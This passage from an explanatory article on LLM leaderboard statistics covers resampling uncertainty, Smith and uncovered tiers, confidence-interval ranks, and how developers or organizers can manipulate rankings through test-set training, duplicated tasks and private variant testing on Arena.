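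Gordienko and colleagues measured this kind of uncertainty on HELM, with accuracy, time and answer length as voters. For each of the 57 exam subjects, they recalculated all three metrics on 10,000 random samples of the questions, with repeats allowed. They did this for the 3,825 combinations of subject and model set that had a consistent majority order. On average, the original winner still beat every other model in 87.1% of samples, and the whole ranking stayed the same in 75.6%. In 5.6% of samples the results contained a cycle, so at least three models would have shared a Smith tier.

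These figures are fairly reassuring for choosing one model, but less so for publishing a complete order. They come mostly from sets of three to five models, and longer lists have more close results that can flip. Differences in response time were not the main source of instability. When the researchers recalculated only the times, the winner stayed the same in 98.2% of samples and the ranking in 95.9%.

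More often, the tasks are a sample from a wider set. Few readers of a coding leaderboard care about its particular tests. The choice of tasks then adds error that more questions per task won't remove. Suppose A would beat B on 60% of all relevant tasks. On ten tasks drawn at random, A wins the majority 63% of the time, ties 20% and loses 17%. Even a model that would beat each of nine rivals on 70% of all tasks ties or loses an average of 1.4 of those nine pairings when ten tasks are drawn.

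Gordienko and colleagues take this second view when they estimate how common cycle-free structures are, treating the 57 subjects as draws from a hypothetical population of similar subjects. For a structure that held on all 57, the 95% interval for its frequency in that population was 93.7% to 100%. But their resampling of questions keeps the subjects and metrics fixed, so the 87.1% doesn't show how the winner would do on other subjects or under other metrics.

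The mix of tasks or voters matters as well. Alqithami shows that an error in the assumed mix can shift a pairwise share by up to half the sum of the absolute errors in the weights. In Khalaf and colleagues' example of English and Spanish voters, a two-point error in the language shares could therefore shift a pairwise share by up to two points, enough to overturn X's 50.6% win over Z.

### One missing comparison

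Some pairs of models may have no head-to-head results. Suppose A beats B and B beats C, but nobody has compared A with C. The top tier contains only A if A would beat C, and all three models if C would beat A, because they would then form a cycle. The uncovered set is the same as the top tier in both cases. More data on the other two pairs cannot show which case holds.

Filling the gap with a 50% share doesn't help, because the top tier would depend on how the rule treats ties. The Smith set would contain all three models, since A doesn't beat C. The Schwartz set, which counts only outright wins, would contain A alone. Leaderboard maintainers with missing pairs should therefore list both possible top tiers or run the missing comparison.

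A Bradley–Terry model predicts the missing result, always with A as the favorite. This is reasonable when cycles are rare, but the model assumes there are no cycles, and Smith tiers are supposed to check whether there are any.

### How often methods recover the right set

Alqithami also tested how well computers can recover these sets from limited data. Soft Tournament Equilibrium replaces the yes-or-no definition of each set with a membership score between 0 and 1 that changes smoothly with the win shares. A neural network that estimates the win shares can then learn from its mistakes about membership as well as about single contests.

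The main experiments used simulated tournaments. The networks trained on 12 alternatives and were then tested on larger groups. About a quarter of the pairs had no comparisons, and the rest had 11 on average, about a fifth of which were ties. Perfect recovery was unlikely with so little data, because some true margins were as small as 0.04, for which the bound is about 2,900 comparisons per pair with 24 alternatives.

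The key test for the uncovered set used tournaments of 24 alternatives in which the true set had between 2 and 23 members. The trained system found the exact set in only 1.16% of cases, compared with 2.02% and 2.53% for two networks that predicted membership directly. It did better than both on partial overlap, measured by F1, which is twice the number of shared members divided by the sum of the two sets' sizes. The system scored 0.668, compared with 0.633 and 0.629 for the direct predictors. Its sets had 10.75 members on average and the true sets had 9.57, so it got the size nearly right but often chose the wrong members.

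A separate experiment predicted the top cycle, another name for the Smith set, by applying a cutoff to the smooth scores. The uncovered-set test used predicted majorities instead, so the two results aren't directly comparable. Among tournaments of 24 alternatives with a top cycle of intermediate size, the cutoff recovered the exact set in 1.89%. The predicted sets averaged 21.1 members, while the true ones averaged 8.5. Exact recovery across all tournaments of 24 was 28.16%, but predicting all 24 alternatives every time would have scored 19.95%, because the true top cycle often includes every alternative.

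Recovery was much better on real votes with a clear winner. In 33 of the 36 election and survey datasets, the uncovered set had a single member. With a tenth of the votes, taking the observed majorities at face value recovered the exact set about 80% of the time. The other three datasets show how much the amount of data matters. In an election with 11 candidates and 902 ballots, the uncovered set had three members, and none of the main methods ever recovered it from a tenth of the ballots. The uncovered set also had three members in an Oakland election with eight candidates and 28,660 ballots, but there the observed majorities recovered it in 75% of samples.

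The smooth scores are not probabilities of membership. With no data, every alternative in a group of three or more gets an uncovered-set score of 0.625. Even with perfect data, a non-member can outscore a member. In one of Alqithami's examples, A has a 50.1% win rate against each of B and C, and B has a 90% win rate against C. A is the Condorcet winner and the only member of either set, yet B scores 0.77 and A scores 0.53. Many leaderboard readers would also prefer B, but the method is meant to find the set, and no cutoff on these scores can select A alone.

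### Tiers from confidence intervals

Most leaderboards that group models do it differently. They calculate an aggregate score with a confidence interval and treat models as tied when the data can't separate them. Arena gives each model a unique rank by score and prints a rank spread beside it. If model *i* has an interval from *Lᵢ* to *Uᵢ*, the ends of its spread are

$$\text{best rank}_i = 1+\#\{j\ne i: L_j>U_i\}$$

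$$\text{worst rank}_i = 1+\#\{j\ne i: U_j>L_i\}$$

The best rank counts only the models that are clearly ahead of *i*, and the worst rank counts every model that might be. Here is an example with three invented models:

| Model | Score | Interval | Rank spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1500 | 1490–1510 | 1–2 |
| Q | 1482 | 1472–1492 | 1–3 |
| R | 1464 | 1454–1474 | 2–3 |

Arena describes two models as tied if their rank spreads overlap. P and R tie under that rule because either could be second, even though R's whole score interval lies below P's. A stricter rule would tie only models whose score intervals overlap. Q would then tie with both P and R, but P and R would not tie with each other, so the ties would not divide the list into groups. Forming tiers would require chaining the overlaps together, which again puts all three models in one tier. Smith tiers give the same result if clear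 differences count as wins and all other pairs count as ties.

Checking whether intervals overlap is also a cautious way to compare two models. If the intervals in the example are 95% intervals with independent errors, P's 18-point lead over Q has a standard error of 7.2 points, and a one-sided test gives a p-value of 0.006. *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks* (2026) builds rank intervals from such tests on every ordered pair, using Holm's correction, which requires stronger evidence when there are many tests. All three differences pass the corrected tests, so the same data would give P, Q and R the exact ranks 1, 2 and 3.

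Rank sets are an earlier version of the idea. *Prediction-Powered Ranking of Large Language Models* (Chatzi, Straitouri et al., 2024) scores each model by the chance that people prefer its answer to that of a randomly chosen rival. Because human votes are expensive, it combines a small number of them with many verdicts from a language-model judge, and uses the human votes to correct for differences between the judge's preferences and people's. Each model then gets a rank set, which is a range of possible ranks. With enough human votes, the probability that every range contains its model's true rank is at least a chosen level, such as 95%. Ranges based only on the verdicts of GPT-3.5, Claude 3 or GPT-4 often conflicted with human preferences.

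A guarantee for the whole list is stronger than a guarantee for one model. *Prompt-Dependent Ranking of Large Language Models with Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) offers both. A developer who quotes one model's rank needs only the comparisons involving that model to be correct, but a leaderboard needs all the comparisons to be correct at once. For a shortlist, *Low Rank for Rank* (2026) sorts models into those that are certainly in the top *K*, those that are certainly not, and those that could still be either, given the data so far.

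### Reporting both kinds of tie

When the intervals around two models' scores overlap, it is uncertain which score is higher. More data narrows the intervals and eventually breaks the tie, unless the scores really are equal. Models can also share a Smith tier because their relative performance differs across tasks, so that their head-to-head results form a cycle. If the cycle is real, more data won't remove it, but with little data a shared tier can also come from chance.

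The lopsided cycle from the section on mathematics shows why a leaderboard should report both. Over 100 tasks, A beats B and B beats C by 51 to 49, while C beats A by 98 to 2. If the tasks are a random sample from a wider set, the results look like this:

| Model | Mean win rate | 95% interval | Rank spread | Smith tier | Alone in the top tier when tasks are resampled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 73.5% | 68.2–78.8% | 1 | 1 | 38% |
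| B | 50.0% | 40.3–59.7% | 2 | 1 | 38% |
| A | 26.5% | 21.2–31.8% | 3 | 1 | 0% |

The intervals don't overlap, so there is little doubt about the order of the mean win rates. A leaderboard with only rank spreads would show a clear ranking and no sign that B might beat C head to head. One with only Smith tiers would show a three-way tie. The last column comes from repeatedly drawing 100 tasks at random from the original 100, with repeats allowed, and recalculating the tiers for each sample. All three models share the top tier in only 24% of these samples. In the other 76%, the top tier contains only B or only C, equally often.

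Two of the cycle's three results are close to even, so the cycle is far from established. Confirming a 51% to 49% split among three models would take about 24,000 tasks by the bound. If the ranking only needs to cover the 100 tasks and their scores are accurate, the cycle holds for those tasks and the last column doesn't apply.

Alqithami's results give some support for publishing such frequencies. One test used 12 sets of rankings from elections and races, each with an uncovered set of intermediate size. With a quarter of the records, a rule based on how often each alternative appeared in simulated sets recovered the exact uncovered set 32% of the time, compared with 11% for taking the observed majorities at face value. On the 36 sets of votes that mostly had a single winner, however, taking the majorities at face value recovered slightly more exact sets than a rule based on simulations.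 The extra column is therefore most useful where the top tier has several members.

Leaderboard organizers can produce this table from data they already have. They should resample questions if the tasks are the only ones they want to draw conclusions about, and resample tasks if the tasks are a sample from a larger set. They should also mark which pairwise results within each tier are settled, so that readers can tell a cycle with three clear wins from one that depends on a single task.

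## How easily each ranking can be manipulated

Manipulation, like sampling error, can put a model in the wrong tier. Its developer can train it on the test questions or enter many versions of it, and whoever picks the tasks can include several that suit it. Topping the mean win rate usually takes more training on test questions than topping the other rankings compared here. The top Smith tier is often the easiest to reach, because a model can enter it by beating a single member.

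### Training on the test questions

*How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* treats each dataset in a benchmark as a voter and training on that dataset as a bribe. In shift bribery, a problem from voting theory, someone pays voters to move one candidate up their rankings without reordering the others. Training on a dataset likewise moves the trained model up that dataset's ranking and keeps its rivals in the same order. The researchers prove that rigging a benchmark this way is identical to shift bribery for any rule that uses only rankings and never lowers a model for doing better on a task.

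Robustness here means the smallest number of datasets on which a developer must train a model to rank it first. Finding that number is NP-hard under the mean win rate, so no known method solves every large case quickly. This difficulty offers little protection against manipulation in practice, because an analysis that calculated exact answers for every model on two benchmarks took no more than about two hours on a laptop.

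They used the two score tables described earlier, with 57 MMLU subjects and 24 BIG-Bench Hard tasks, and tried to promote each model in turn. The table gives the median number of datasets needed, both for all models and for the quarter of models with the highest mean scores.

| Rule | MMLU, all models | MMLU, top quarter | BIG-Bench Hard, all models | BIG-Bench Hard, top quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
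| Mean score | 16 | 6.5 | 13 | 9 |
| Median score | 23 | 9.5 | 12 | 10 |
| Pairwise majority | 29 | 18 | 12 | 12 |
| Mean win rate | 44.5 | 21 | 22 | 18 |

An invented example with 24 tasks and thousands of models shows how such numbers arise. The leader averages 75 points out of 100 and beats 95% of its rivals on a typical task. The developer's model scores 50 and beats half of its rivals on every task. Training the developer's model on a task raises its score on that task to 100.

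When models are ranked by mean score, the developer has to make up 25 points per task, or 600 in total. Training on a task adds 50 points, so training on 12 tasks is enough. A perfect score on one task exceeds the leader's score there, and the surplus offsets a deficit on another task.

The mean win rate allows almost no such surplus, because a model can't do better than first place and the leader is already close to first on most tasks. The developer has to raise its model's average from 50% to 95%. Training on a task adds at most 50 percentage points to a total that must rise by 1,080, so the developer has to train on at least 22 tasks.

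Under pairwise majority, half the tasks are always enough, because a model that comes first on half of them can't lose to any other model. Half, rounded up, is 29 of 57 subjects and 12 of 24 tasks, which are also the medians in the table. A typical model therefore gets little help from the tasks it already does well on. The count treats a tie as enough, so 12 tasks may bring only a 12–12 draw with some rivals, and a Smith set would include those rivals too.

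The mean win rate isn't always the hardest ranking to manipulate. On BIG-Bench Hard, only 0.33% of models could reach the top by training on five tasks or fewer under pairwise majority, compared with 0.49% under the mean win rate and 0.98% under the mean. These cases matter most because a developer is more likely to cheat when training on a few tasks is enough.

All the figures rest on assumptions that favor the developer: that training affects only the promoted model, never lowers its scores on other tasks, and always produces a perfect score. The researchers acknowledge that, in practice, training on leaked questions may raise a score only partway and harm performance on other tasks.

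Assuming perfect scores may also make the mean look easier to manipulate than it is. If training in the invented case raised scores only to 80, each task would add 30 points instead of 50, and the developer would need 20 tasks instead of 12. The numbers for pairwise majority and the mean win rate wouldn't change, as long as 80 still earned first place on each trained task. The study is therefore good evidence that the mean win rate is hard to manipulate, but weaker evidence that the mean is easy to manipulate. It still counts against HELM's switch from the mean win rate to the mean, which HELM's organizers made for other reasons.

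### Entering the top tier

The study's target under pairwise majority is for a model to beat or tie every rival. Reaching the top tier of a tiered leaderboard is easier because a model only has to beat or tie one member of that tier, as shown in the section on mathematics.

Suppose models A, B and C form the top tier in a comparison on nine tasks, and a developer wants to promote another model, X.

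| Tasks | Order, best to worst |
|---|---|
| 1, 2 and 3 | A, B, C, X |
| 4, 5 and 6 | B, C, X, A |
| 7 | C, X, A, B |
| 8 and 9 | C, A, B, X |

A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by six tasks to three. X loses to A by five tasks to four, to B by eight to one, and to C by nine to zero, so it has the second tier to itself. If the developer trains X on task 1 and it comes first there, X beats A by five tasks to four, and all four models share the top tier. Other goals cost more:

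| Goal for X | Tasks to train on |
|---|---|
| Enter the Smith set | 1 |
| Enter the uncovered set | 4 |
| Come first on mean win rate | 4 |
| Beat every rival | 5 |

After training on task 1, X is in the same tier as C, although C still outscores it on eight of the nine tasks. The mean win rates are 30% for X and 63% for C, so an aggregate score would show how little has changed. With only four models, it is also slightly easier to reach the top by mean win rate than by pairwise majority, which is another reason not to assume that the benchmark study's ordering of the rules holds in general.

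Entering the Smith set is sometimes harder than this. If X came last on all nine tasks, it would need to win five to beat any member, and those five wins would also make it the Condorcet winner. X can get in by gaining only a few tasks if it narrowly loses to at least one member, which is common among leading models. Sharing the top tier is also less valuable than holding first place alone, though a developer could still advertise that its model is in the top tier.

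The uncovered set is harder for an outside model to enter than the Smith set. In *Refining Tournament Solutions via Margin of Victory*, Brill, Schmidt-Kraepelin and Suksompong (2019) prove that in a table without ties, the number of pairwise results an outsider must reverse can grow with the number of models, *n*, but never exceeds log₂ *n*, rounded up. For 32 models the limit is five, compared with one for the Smith set. The researchers point out that a low limit makes a rule easy to manipulate, whatever the results are.

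Reversing a single head-to-head result can still require training on many tasks if the original margin is wide. But the uncovered set is the better choice where manipulation is a concern. In the nine-task example, training on one task doesn't get X into the uncovered set, because C beats X and also beats A, the only model X beats.

### Copying tasks

Whoever chooses the tasks can change a ranking without changing any model. Adding near-copies of a task gives it extra votes under pairwise majority and extra weight under the mean. In the five-model table from the first section, only task 1 ranks the models in the order A, B, C, D, E. The next table shows the effect of adding copies of that task with the same scores.

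| Copies added | Mean score and mean win rate | Smith tiers |
|---|---|---|
| None | C, B, A, D, E | {A, B, C, D}, {E} |
| One | A, B and C tie, then D, E | {A, B, C, D}, {E} |
| Two | A, B, C, D, E | {A}, {B}, {C}, {D}, {E} |

Adding one copy of task 1 removes C's lead under both averages but does not change the tiers. With two copies, task 1 makes up three of the five tasks and alone decides every pairwise result. The other two tasks still affect the mean. If C had scored 100 on both, its mean would be 82 and A's 80, but A would still beat C by three tasks to two. Smith tiers are therefore harder to manipulate than the averages with a little copying, but easier with a lot.

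Organizers can also do this by accident, for instance by testing the same skill in several formats. *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (2018) argues that adding a redundant copy of a task or a model should not change a ranking, and notes that plain averages and Elo ratings fail this requirement. Pairwise majority also fails it when a task is copied.

In *Re-evaluating Open-ended Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Liu, Gemp and colleagues (2025) tested how far duplicating prompts can move a model's rating. A language model judged 17 models' answers to 500 prompts, and Gemini 1.5 Pro ranked at or near the top. After they added 250 copies of prompts on which Gemini had done badly, it was well down the Elo ranking.

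Under the paper's own method, Gemini 1.5 Pro stayed first even with 500 prompt copies. The method treats evaluation as a game in which one player chooses prompts that separate the models and two others choose models to compete. A copied prompt gives the first player no new option, and the method splits the original prompt's weight among its copies. The rankings are guaranteed to stay the same only when the copies are exact, but they changed gradually with near-copies. Gemini 1.5 Pro was also the judge, so the experiment is poor evidence about which model is best, but that matters little for a test of copying.

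The same researchers simulated developers aiming for a high rating. In 32 trials, models selected for their Elo ratings increasingly specialized in whichever skill the initial prompts over-represented. Copied tasks can therefore influence which models developers build, as well as how those models rank.

Voting theory offers little help with copied tasks. It has long studied rules that ignore copied candidates, but as Liu and colleagues point out, ignoring copied votes would contradict its purpose, since a thousand people with the same opinion should count as a thousand. Copies of a test question, however, add no information. Maximal lotteries calculated from pairwise majorities are also vulnerable, because copied tasks can reverse the majorities before the calculation starts. *Deviation Ratings* (2025) describes a generalization of maximal lotteries, called Nash averaging, that copies don't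 affect when it is applied to models playing against tasks.

A simpler precaution is to group similar tasks and give each group one vote, as long as the organizers fix the groups before they see any results. Since July 2025, Arena has capped the number of votes it keeps on each of its users' most frequent prompts, which removes about 10% of all votes, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog*. It detects repeats with a hash, a short code calculated from the text, so someone who rewords a prompt each time could probably avoid the cap.

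### Testing many variants and publishing one

A developer can also enter many versions of a model and publish only the best result. *The Leaderboard Illusion* reports that Meta tested 27 private variants on Arena in the month before it released Llama 4, and that Google tested ten between January and March 2025. Meta's total was 43 including variants on Arena's separate image leaderboard. The paper found no private variants from academic labs.

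Publishing the best of several scores inflates the result even if all the variants are equally good, because the highest score is likely to be a lucky one. To demonstrate this, the researchers entered the same version of Aya Vision 8B twice under different names. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of the larger Aya Vision 32B scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

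Arena replied that the confidence intervals of the identical copies overlap, so the gap in their scores is ordinary noise. That is true, but the objection was that a developer could publish only the higher-scoring copy.

The two sides also disagree about the size of the advantage. *The Leaderboard Illusion* reports its simulated gain inconsistently, as about 100 points from ten variants in one passage and about 50 points from 20 in another. Arena objected that the result depends on how much the simulated variants differ, which the researchers chose arbitrarily. Arena estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes, shrinking toward zero as new votes arrive.

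A rough calculation supports Arena's figure for variants of equal quality. A rating based on 3,000 evenly split votes has a standard error of about 6 points, and the highest of 50 such ratings is on average 2.2 standard errors too high, or about 14 points. If the variants differ in quality, the gain can be larger, but part of it reflects a better model. Arena approves of testing that helps developers find their best model.

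Private testing also gives developers more of the prompts that Arena's users type, since more variants bring in more prompts, and new votes don't remove this advantage. In an experiment for *The Leaderboard Illusion*, increasing the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70% raised its win rate on ArenaHard from 23.5% to 49.9%. Arena pointed out that ArenaHard is a fixed set of 500 prompts judged by a language model, so the result may not carry over to human votes. A model that improves on typical Arena prompts should do better against all its rivals, so neither scores nor tiers would protect against this advantage.

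Both sides have a stake in the dispute. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which had its own models on Arena, and Arena earns money by evaluating models for AI companies.

Arena first defended its policy by saying it publishes a score only for the version a developer releases. The software developer Simon Willison objected that this ignores the main problem, since a company can still submit dozens of models and choose the one with the highest score. In September 2025, Arena added a "preliminary" label for models that developers had tested anonymously before release. The label stays until the released model has enough new votes.

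Arena's current policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, still allows each developer to test several private variants, receive the results privately, and withdraw variants. *The Leaderboard Illusion* had recommended publishing every score and setting a public limit, such as three variants at a time. For models that appear on Arena before their official release, the policy requires written confirmation that the released model will be identical. New votes reduce the advantage from luck, but about half of that advantage remains if the final score combines 3,000 old votes with 3,000 new ones.

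### What variants do to tiers and scores

Smith tiers would be more exposed to this kind of selection than Arena's scores. In a hypothetical list of 23 models, each pair has 147 votes, the average in Khalaf and colleagues' Arena data. The leader beats every rival. A developer's model would win 45% of votes against the leader in the long run, which puts it 35 points behind on Arena's scale. The developer tests 27 equally good variants.

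Each variant collects about 3,200 votes, so the luckiest one should gain about 12 Bradley–Terry points, only a third of the gap. To enter the top tier, a variant needs to win only 74 of its 147 votes against the leader. One variant has an 11% chance of doing so by luck, and the chance that at least one of 27 does is about 96%. The Bradley–Terry rating is harder to manipulate this way because it uses a variant's votes against all its rivals, whereas entry into the top tier can depend on one close pairing.

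The comparison reverses when a developer lists all the variants publicly, because even exact copies can change the other models' mean win rates. In the five-model table, C leads, with B second and A third. If three copies of B are added and ties count as half a win, the mean win rates become 62% for A, 60% for B and 57% for C, which reverses the order of the top three. A benefits because it outscores B on two tasks and is now compared with four identical models instead of one. A developer could therefore help one of its models by entering several copies of another model that the first usually beats.

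Arena's scores can shift in the same way. Its weighting gives ten variants of one model ten times as much influence on other models' averages as a single version, no matter how few votes each variant has received.

Exact copies can't move any other model to a different Smith tier. A copy of B beats and loses to the same rivals as B and ties with B, so it joins B's tier. A developer with a model in the top tier could fill that tier with copies of it, but this wouldn't push any other model out.

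This protection doesn't extend to near-copies, whose votes or scores differ slightly. If B is in the second tier, a single variant of B that beats a top-tier model by luck can merge the two tiers. Organizers can guard against this by repeating that comparison with new voters and prompts. In the Arena example, a variant that beat the leader by luck would have an 11% chance of winning again over another 147 votes.
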